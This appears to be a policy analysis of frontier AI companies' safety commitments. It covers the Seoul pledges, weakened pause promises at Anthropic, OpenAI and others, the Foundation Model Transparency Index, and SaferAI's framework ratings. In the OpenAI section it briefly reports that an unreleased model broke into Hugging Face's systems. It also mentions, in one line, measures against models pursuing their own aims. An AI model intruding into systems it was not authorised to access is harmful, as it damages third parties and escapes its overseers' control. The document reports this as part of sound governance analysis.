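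Six signatories on METR's list had published no such framework: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, and the later signatories 01.AI and MiniMax. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. In July 2026, almost a year and a half after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a framework.

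The Seoul summit did not prompt all twelve frameworks either. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed within months, and Google DeepMind published its own in the month of the summit. The summit therefore prompted at most nine, and possibly fewer, since some companies might have written theirs anyway.

The watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) graded what the companies had written and announced in February 2025 that ten of the 16 original signatories had publicly failed to fulfil every part of the promise. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The group found vague risk thresholds at every company. A count of frameworks would not show these problems.

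It is harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. In a summary of the Seoul commitments, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed both Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks as "substantially implemented", based on the companies' own survey answers. The following year, its reviewers found that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. If they were right, xAI could have fully implemented its framework and still had nothing in place that would stop a release.

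### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In March 2025, METR (2025) compared the published frameworks and counted conditions for halting deployment among their common elements. Those conditions have since changed considerably, and Anthropic's changes are the best documented.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models of a certain capability. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safeguards fell behind. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it reaffirmed that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

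Anthropic had already begun changing smaller parts of the policy. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it first put the level-three safeguards into force, it excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from that level's security standard. It explained that the relevant dangers were more likely to come from many users getting round a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing its weights.

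Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in February 2026, removed the unconditional promise. The current version (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which depend on competitors.

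| Situation when safeguards are inadequate | Before February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Pause | Delay, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause | No promise to pause, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" it |

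The last row describes a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a pause commitment would matter most. The new promises also apply only to models that Anthropic calls highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. For models that could help amateurs make known biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections but does not mention a pause.

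The condition in the second row is demanding because Anthropic must have strong evidence about every competitor with such a model. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the situation applies. If each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of having strong safeguards that were visible from outside, the chance that all four did would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

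Conditional promises can also fail to restrain anyone when every company makes them. Suppose two companies each promise to pause for better safeguards only if the other already has strong ones. If both have strong safeguards, both promises bind, and neither company can let its standards slip. But if both are careless, neither promise binds, and each company can race ahead without breaking its word. Unconditional promises from both companies would not have allowed this.

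### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gives a serious argument for the change. It argues that the risk to the world depends on all developers, so if only the careful ones pause, the careless ones will determine how fast AI advances. A company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

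Anthropic also doubted that a single company could meet the requirements for the higher safety levels. It cites the research organisation RAND, which described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. To its credit, it says it rejected this option because it would undermine the policy's purpose.

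The argument about competitors still depends on a counterfactual that outsiders can't check. A pause by one company reduces total risk if it removes more danger than it adds by giving up a lead to somebody worse. Anthropic's executives would have to make that judgment with a great deal of money depending on the answer. The company concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before it had been tested.

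Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the company broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises.

A more charitable reading is that the old promise was never a good guide to what Anthropic would do. If the company would not have paused in a close race anyway, the new text describes its plans more accurately and does not make the world more dangerous. The new text is also more informative in some respects, since Anthropic now has to publish a risk report on its models every three to six months and get an outside review if a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. But this reading gives little reason to trust pledges, because it implies that for over two years people counted a promise the company would not have kept.

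### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI had revised its policy to take competitors into account ten months before Anthropic did. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model posing more than a "medium risk". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to release a model with what it calls High capability once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It also requires such safeguards during development for a model with Critical capability.

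The revision also lets OpenAI loosen its rules if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) attributes the change to commercial pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead says that safety will increasingly depend on real-world safeguards, and presents the update as strengthening the requirements for them. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice", which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the company has broken the rule.

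In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that another then-unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to one kind of training on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored.

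This is better evidence of a safety norm than any signature, because the company lost time and money by doing it. But it is hard to credit to the pledge, because OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing security failure and might have stopped to fix it without a framework. The threshold did have some effect, since OpenAI tightened its monitoring of Astra after deciding that the model might be Critical. However, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework just as its models approached the thresholds in it.

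Google DeepMind had promised less to begin with. In the 2024 version of its framework, it undertook to "formulate a response plan", which might or might not include a pause, when a model passed its early-warning tests. The company has since revised the framework three times and describes the revisions as improvements. In a post on the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to give the most serious threats the most rigorous treatment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the April 2026 version, also calls the latest update an improvement overall, but criticises the framework's thin section on governance and its reliance on the company's own judgement.

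The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them by making the pledges depend on competitors. It urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents confirm the finding about them, but the finding about Google DeepMind and Meta is the Institute's judgement.

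The companies still have some interest in pausing. The Institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed, within days of each other, the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive also said he would support a pause. All of them wanted several companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

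### More frameworks, weaker promises

The number of companies with a safety framework rose from two at the end of 2023 to three by the end of May 2024 and twelve by the end of 2025. Used as a proxy, that count suggests a norm spreading quickly, but it still includes the four companies that the Institute thinks have retreated from pausing. Those four include the first three companies to adopt frameworks.

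Counting revisions to a safety policy can make a company look diligent even when some of those revisions weaken the policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Some of the later edits strengthened it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Other edits weakened it. Since July, the company has had to share complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could see them.

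A checklist of contents would do only slightly better. Anthropic would get a tick for having conditions for halting in its framework both before and after February 2026. Similarly, Meta published a fuller framework and rose from sixth to fourth in the Institute's ranking, in the same edition that listed it among the companies retreating from their pledges.

The Seoul text permits much of this. The signatories agreed that their approaches to every numbered paragraph "may evolve" as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. That includes the paragraph in which they promise not to develop or deploy dangerous models. A company can therefore drop the central promise, publish its reasons (as Anthropic did at length), and argue that it is still keeping the commitments.

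A more useful measure would be the number of companies that promise to stop regardless of what their competitors do. Measuring this would require reading every new version of each pledge, which takes longer than checking whether a web page exists.

### When pledges become law

Defenders of voluntary frameworks can reasonably reply that even if individual promises weakened, the practice of writing frameworks spread into law, which no company can revise. Anthropic counts this among its policy's successes and says the principles behind the voluntary frameworks helped inform early legislation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, goes further and calls the frameworks a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

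California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

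Companies choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and the Future of Life Institute lists it among voluntary commitments. But the code gives companies a way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on them whether or not they sign.

A law is better evidence of a norm than a signed pledge because it covers companies that would never have volunteered, it carries penalties, and a company can't withdraw from it when a competitor pulls ahead. Legal deadlines also seem to affect what companies do. The Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached, although it thought the results had "weak teeth".

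It is less clear that the voluntary frameworks caused the laws. Anthropic has an interest in saying they did, and legislators might have borrowed the same idea from aviation or nuclear power even if no AI company had written a framework. Anthropic also reports that government action on AI safety has been slow and that the subject has little traction at the federal level. A few state laws are decent evidence that those legislatures accept the norm, but weaker evidence that the people who build the models accept it.

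The laws have also taken up the norm of publishing a safety framework more readily than the much more demanding norm of stopping work on a dangerous model. Anthropic credits them with requiring developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but the promises about stopping remain in documents that companies write and revise themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a separate document for the law. Anthropic has its Frontier Compliance Framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework covering California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still contains the practices that go beyond what the law requires.

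Once publication is compulsory, the number of published frameworks will mostly show how many companies the laws cover. We could learn more from audits, because an auditor can look inside a company and would not have to score it zero for not disclosing its security measures. How much we learn will depend largely on the standard the auditors use. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own policy, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". If an audit only checks a company against its own framework, a company that promises little will pass easily, and one that promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do will take a legal risk that they do not.

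## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities score each company publicly and then ask it to fill the gaps, whereas the study of the White House pledges could credit companies only with what they had already published. They have published the index three times, which makes it the best available before-and-after test of whether a scorecard changes what companies do.

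*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) divides transparency into 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-two cover how a company builds its model, including the data, labour and computing power it uses. Another 33 cover the model itself, such as its size, abilities and risks, and 35 cover how people access and use it. A company earns one point for each indicator satisfied by its disclosures about its flagship model.

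Two researchers score every indicator separately and settle their disagreements, which affected about 15% of scores in the first two editions and 11% in the third. They then send the results to the companies, which can contest them. All ten companies replied in 2023, and eight disputed some of their scores. That edition relied on public documents alone. Since 2024 the team has also invited companies to write their own reports covering each indicator. The team publishes these reports, which may contain information that the company had never released.

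The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the latest edition, gave IBM 95, the highest score so far. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The table shows the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Wrote its own report in 2025 |
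|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Yes |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | No |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Yes |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Yes |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Yes |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | No |

### What companies disclosed when asked

The second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), used the same indicators and the same standard for earning a point as the first, so a change in criteria can't explain the rise from 37 to 58. All eight developers that appeared in both editions improved, by 19 points on average.

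Most of the rise came from the new reports. On average, a company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score. Without those points the average would have been about 44. The other seven points of the increase could reflect different companies, newer models, or documents that the researchers had overlooked in 2023. Overlooked documents are a real possibility, because when the team tried an AI agent on six companies in 2025, it found relevant material that the human searchers had missed on about 13 indicators per company.

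Some of the new information was substantial. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs published its first model card, a document describing a model's properties and limits, for a model it was already selling.

Other points take companies almost no effort to earn. Scores for disclosing the use of human labour to produce training data rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies stated that they used no outside labour. Companies that did not say this scored 36%. OpenAI gained one point over its 2023 score only by explaining that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. But scores for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Companies risk lawsuits if that data turns out to contain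 copyrighted or private material.

It is also unclear whether the companies changed their behaviour because of the ranking or because of the request for information. The team borrowed a test from research on face recognition. In 2018, an audit showed that three companies' systems made more errors on some demographic groups than on others. A year later, those three had improved considerably, while two companies left out of the audit still showed large gaps. If the 2023 ranking had worked the same way, the companies it covered should have scored well above newcomers in 2024, but they were only about one point ahead.

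The team had never scored the newcomers before, but it had asked them for a report, as it had the others. This suggests that asking for reports had more effect than ranking developers. But the comparison is imperfect. Three of the six newcomers had released their models' weights, compared with three of the other eight developers, and developers that do so tend to score higher. All six newcomers could also have read the first edition, and all had agreed to take part, unlike five of the 19 developers the team contacted.

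Bommasani and colleagues conclude only that the index "likely contributes" to greater transparency, and admit that establishing why a company changes its behaviour is notoriously difficult. Some companies told the researchers they took part because customers had asked for the information.

### Why the average fell in 2025

Most of the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 comes from a change in which companies the team scored. Five developers that averaged about 63 in 2024 were missing in 2025, and four new ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. For the nine companies in the table, the average fell from 55.3 to 49.2. So about six of the 17 points come from lower scores for the same companies, and the other 11 from the change in companies.

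The average for the nine also combines large gains and losses. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while the other seven fell by an average of almost 15. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37.

Changes to the indicators could explain part of this. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, while 55 were new and the team reworked the other 36. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it trained the model to have. Other indicators became easier, such as those that now cover only a company's five largest data sources instead of all of them. Scoring the 2025 disclosures against the old list would show how much difference the changes made.

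But some companies did withhold information they used to provide. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported how much computing power it had used for training and estimated the energy at 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. In 2025 it gave neither figure for its newer model and pointed to its suppliers' sustainability programmes. OpenAI used to name Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, but stopped naming one. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. The older information is still public, but it describes models these companies have since replaced.

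Mistral's fall probably has all of these causes except the change in line-up. The criteria were new, the company did not write its own report this time, and it kept the weights of its new flagship model private, whereas anyone could download those of its 2024 flagship. The published scores don't show how many of the 37 points each cause accounts for. The team's summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), mentions the new criteria but presents the overall 17-point fall as a real decline. The examples support a real decline for several companies, but not for the full 17 points.

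The third edition suggests that repeated scoring does not keep pushing companies towards openness. The share of contacted developers that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One that declined said its team was too busy. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. Random scoring errors tend to pull extreme scores back towards the average but would not normally turn the top two into the bottom two, so evidently neither company valued a good rank enough to defend it.

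No fourth edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Any improvement in scores in the next edition will be harder to credit to the index, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues designed their data indicators to match the official template for that summary, and expect the law to raise scores.

### How much taking part is worth

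The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers had to write averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. A company can disclose things that no outsider could find, such as how it organises its staff, and companies that are willing to write a report may already be more open.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as its model's weights or terms of use. Writing a report gives little advantage on these, because the researchers could find the items themselves. The companies that wrote reports still did better, scoring 4.6 out of six against 3.5 for the others. This gap is much smaller than the one in the overall scores, so both explanations are probably right.

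Companies can also raise their scores by contesting them. In 2025 companies clarified or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by almost ten points and AI21 Labs' score by 19 points. A ten-point difference between two companies may therefore mean only that one put more staff time into its replies. IBM followed the researchers' instructions especially closely, and almost all of its answers copy the format of the examples they supplied.

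The Stanford institutes that house the index have partnerships with both IBM and Google, which may raise another suspicion about IBM's first place. The team discloses the partnerships and states that they did not affect the scoring. Readers can partly check this because the company reports are public.

The largest American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. This fits Amazon, which came last in 2023 with 12 points and gained 29 within months. It fits Meta less well, because Meta let its score fall by almost half.

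A simpler explanation is that these companies have similar secrets and similar legal concerns. They score poorly on training data and computing power, where disclosure could help competitors or people suing them, and better on usage policies, which they need to publish anyway. Google told the team that figures for its computing power could help rivals work out its methods. Anthropic gave the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators. There is no good way to choose between the two explanations, because there are only five companies and the researchers proposed theirs after seeing the scores.

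### EleutherAI's objections

Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) published a detailed critique of the index in the month it first appeared, with EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* argued that the index really measured how well a company documents a commercial product. The critics were not neutral, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the models in the index, or belonged to institutions that had. The index gave BLOOM-Z, which came from an open research collaboration, 53 points, while the critics thought it deserved 85.

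Machine-learning researchers usually call a model transparent if they can get the model, its training data and the procedures used to evaluate it. EleutherAI calculated that releasing the weights and the data was directly worth only three points out of 100. The index team replied in correspondence that releasing weights helped a developer on six indicators. But GPT-4 earned five of those six points even though OpenAI keeps its weights private, so only one point depended on releasing them.

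GPT-4 also received half the available points for its methods and for basic facts about the model, although according to EleutherAI, OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it built the model. The critics feared a "pay-to-win" game in which companies hire staff to write a document for every indicator, useful or not. This would be a Goodhart effect, because the score would rise without an increase in the openness it is meant to measure. They also objected to treating long discussions of possible harms as transparency, and compared such discussions to a gun company's pamphlets about firearm injuries.

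Many indicators made little sense for a free research model. BLOOM-Z lost points for lacking policies on user data, even though nobody was collecting any. The Index team replied that it would award those points to a developer that stated it did not store or sell such data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything somebody might accuse them of.

The 2024 edition dealt with some of this by letting developers point to their own documents. An open model, StarCoder, came first with 85 points. But the indicators stayed the same, and companies that asked for a "not applicable" rating did not get one.

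The larger changes came in 2025, and several match what EleutherAI had asked for. A company can no longer claim that outsiders can reproduce its tests unless it releases the code and the prompts. In response to the complaint that companies renting computing power often can't know their energy figures, such a company can now earn the energy point by naming the supplier that holds them. The team now scores only companies, and reports how much the companies' replies changed the scores. Nathan Lambert, the critique's first author, was one of the outside reviewers of the new indicators. Wan and colleagues attribute the changes to recent research, industry developments and lessons from earlier editions, so it is uncertain how much the critique contributed. Only one of the 100 indicators covers releasing a model's weights, as before.

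Writer and AI21 Labs took second and third place in 2025, far ahead of Google and Meta, even though EleutherAI had feared that the biggest companies would win because they could easily afford the staff to prepare disclosures. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know more about a model before building on it. A high score now also requires more than paperwork. IBM was the only company that described its training data in enough detail for others to replicate it and gave outside parties access to the data.

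The criticism still applies to the lowest-scoring companies. All 13 companies satisfied the same four indicators, which cover terms of use, a log of changes, and rules on who may use the model and for what. xAI earned four of its 14 points from these routine documents.

### What the score says about safety

Most of the index has little to do with catastrophic risk. In the 2025 edition, five indicators cover a model's risks and another five cover the measures a company builds into the model or uses to prevent its theft. A few more cover topics such as incident reports and whistleblower protection. The rest include indicators on water consumption, the sources of licensed data and the number of users. These may be worth knowing, but a company can score well on them while revealing little about its model's dangers.

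On the ten indicators about risks and safeguards, the order of the companies looks quite different.

| Company | Overall score | Points on the ten risk and safeguard indicators |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 |
| Google | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 |

OpenAI disclosed more about risks and safeguards than Writer did, even though its overall score is less than half of Writer's. Anyone using the index to judge how open companies are about risks should therefore use the detailed scores, not the total.

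Even those ten points reward disclosure, not good results. IBM reported that its model scored between 0.81 and 0.87 in seven categories on a test of harmful behaviour, where higher is safer. It would have earned the same point by reporting 0.2. IBM's first place is therefore no evidence that its models are less risky than anyone else's. They may be less risky, since IBM put the total cost of its flagship at about $10 million, and a model that cheap probably can't do much of what people fear from the most advanced systems. But that would be due to the model's limited abilities, not to IBM's disclosures.

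Disclosure can still reduce risk indirectly if outsiders use it to find problems and companies then fix them. So far, companies have disclosed little that outsiders can use this way. Only four of the 13 companies tested their models' risks before release and published the results at the time, and only IBM released what others would need to repeat the tests. No company enabled outsiders to reproduce its tests of its safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues warned in their first edition that companies often keep their bad practices, even when these are public, unless citizens or governments pressure them.

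The best sign that the index can lead companies to disclose safety-relevant information is what they have published about protecting model weights from theft. The White House study had found that most signatories published nothing on this. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index described their measures, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both cite security elsewhere as a reason for secrecy. Companies can evidently say something about their defences without helping thieves. To find out whether the defences work, somebody would have to attack them or inspect them from the inside.

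## SaferAI's ratings of company safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, scores what companies have written in their safety frameworks about finding and controlling catastrophic risks. Its ratings relate much more closely to these risks than most of the transparency index does. SaferAI's main study, published in December 2025 and since revised, covers the twelve companies with published frameworks.

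### From a sentence to a score

The study has 65 indicators in four groups, and each group counts for a quarter of the total score. *Risk identification* covers how a company looks for dangers and works out how they could lead to harm. *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers how much risk the company will accept and the thresholds at which it must act. *Risk treatment* covers security, safeguards and monitoring. *Risk governance* covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who checks the results.

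SaferAI adapted the indicators from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It calls them an aspirational benchmark and accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Each indicator is scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A zero means that the framework doesn't mention the subject. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another did it for the other three groups. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency. SaferAI published its reasons for every score, with quotations from the frameworks.

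SaferAI uses three equally weighted indicators to rate a company's *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. A company can earn marks for describing its tolerance in words, for attaching probabilities to the scenarios it describes, and for expressing the tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. SaferAI's example of a fully numerical tolerance is a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage.

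Amazon's framework names capabilities that would trigger extra safeguards, such as enabling a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a biological weapon. It never states how much risk Amazon would accept. The raters treated the thresholds as an implied tolerance, worth 25% on the first indicator, and gave zero on the other two. That averages to 8.3%. Amazon also got zero for its process for choosing a tolerance, which makes up a fifth of the marks on the subject, so its score for the whole subject was

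0.8 × 8.3% + 0.2 × 0% ≈ 6.7%.

Risk tolerance makes up 35% of the risk analysis and evaluation score, which makes up 25% of the total. Amazon's 6.7 on risk tolerance therefore contributed 0.35 × 0.25 × 6.7 ≈ 0.6 points to its overall score of 18.

Other companies did better on the first indicator. Meta got 75% for listing the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area it covers, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. xAI got 50% for naming more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but it set no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got 10%, because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

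The scores on the second indicator are less consistent. OpenAI got 10% for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Meta got 10% for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risk. xAI got zero, although it had given figures much like OpenAI's. The difference changes the overall score by only about a quarter of a point, but SaferAI admits that reasonable raters could disagree on this kind of judgement. The two reviewers checked existing scores instead of scoring from scratch, so there is no agreement rate to compare with the White House study's.

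### The results and the peer ceiling

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. This report adds the last column of the table, which averages the three groups other than governance. All figures are percentages.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
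| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 20 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 | 23 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 | 16 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 | 17 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 | 13 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
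| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 | 7 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Peer ceiling | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 | 47 |

The *peer ceiling* in the last row is the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best existing text on every indicator. Its governance section, for example, would combine G42's risk committee, OpenAI's safety advisory group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the company's safety policy. This company would score 54%, three times the median.

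SaferAI takes the gap as a sign that many low scores may reflect companies' choices more than the difficulty of doing better. The argument is strongest for governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and an AI company could set them up too. In risk analysis and evaluation, even the imaginary company gets only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods to copy.

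The ceiling is probably somewhat too high, though, because taking the best of twelve scores also selects for the raters' most generous mistakes. This is the regressional Goodhart effect again. If twelve companies had equally good text on some indicator and the raters' errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 16 points too high on average. The real excess must be smaller, since the companies differ and many of the scores are clear zeros.

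On 16 of the 65 indicators, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers the leading developers. The leaders might be able to learn from these companies. SaferAI also suggests that companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises about dangerous models when nobody expects them to build one soon.

### Where almost everyone scores zero

On some indicators there is hardly any good text to copy.

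| What a company would have to write | Highest score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|
| How it will look for unknown kinds of risk before release | 10% | 9 |
| That it will revise its risk scenarios after red-teaming finds something new | 10% | 11 |
| Its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability | 0% | 12 |
| Why it accepts more risk than industries such as aviation do, if it does | 0% | 12 |
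| How regulators or the public will help set its tolerance | 10% | 11 |
| A measurable target for its safeguards against misuse | 10% | 10 |
| That outside evaluators may write their reports without interference | 0% | 12 |

Most companies use phrases like "meaningful uplift" for the danger and "moderate levels" for the remaining risk, and an outsider can't tell when either applies. A measurable target might be that attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeed less than 1% of the time.

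Measures against a model that pursues its own aims are almost as scarce, with a median score of 6%. The companies have a fair excuse, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable model won't do this. They have no such excuse for the last row of the table, because they could let an outside evaluator report freely by adding a sentence to a contract, without any scientific progress.

At least one of the zero scores, OpenAI's for looking for unknown risks, used to be higher. OpenAI's first framework set up a workstream for finding new categories of catastrophic risk and described its existing list as "almost certainly not exhaustive". The later version dropped this.

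### How much the weights matter

Without the governance group, OpenAI passes Anthropic by more than three points. G42 falls from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind, and Naver replaces Cohere at the bottom. Dropping any of the other three groups leaves Anthropic first, OpenAI second and G42 third.

Governance affects the ranking more than its equal weight suggests because the companies differ more on it. Their governance scores range from 7 to 49%, compared with 5 to 28% for risk analysis and evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI would tie for the lead if governance's weight fell from 25% to about 19% and the other groups shared the difference equally.

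SaferAI set the weights by its own judgement. A large weight for governance makes sense, because someone has to be able to stop a launch when waiting could cost the company money. But the data give no reason to choose 25% over 19%. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore best read as level, with both well ahead of the rest.

G42's position needs more caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as SaferAI discloses several times. Even if the scoring was fair, G42 would benefit from the help of the organisation that set the criteria. G42's framework earned 90% for its management risk committee, its promise of annual external audits and its channel for anonymous complaints. Outside raters could check for favouritism by scoring all twelve frameworks with the company names removed.

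Removing G42 would lower the peer ceiling only from 54% to about 52%, because G42 alone has the top score on just three indicators.

Some individual weights are harder to defend than the equal split between groups. A company can earn up to 0.8 points for a strong "tone from the top", meaning language that makes its commitment to managing risk clear. xAI got half of these points, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings earns less than 0.2 points, though an outsider would learn more from it than from any amount of such language.

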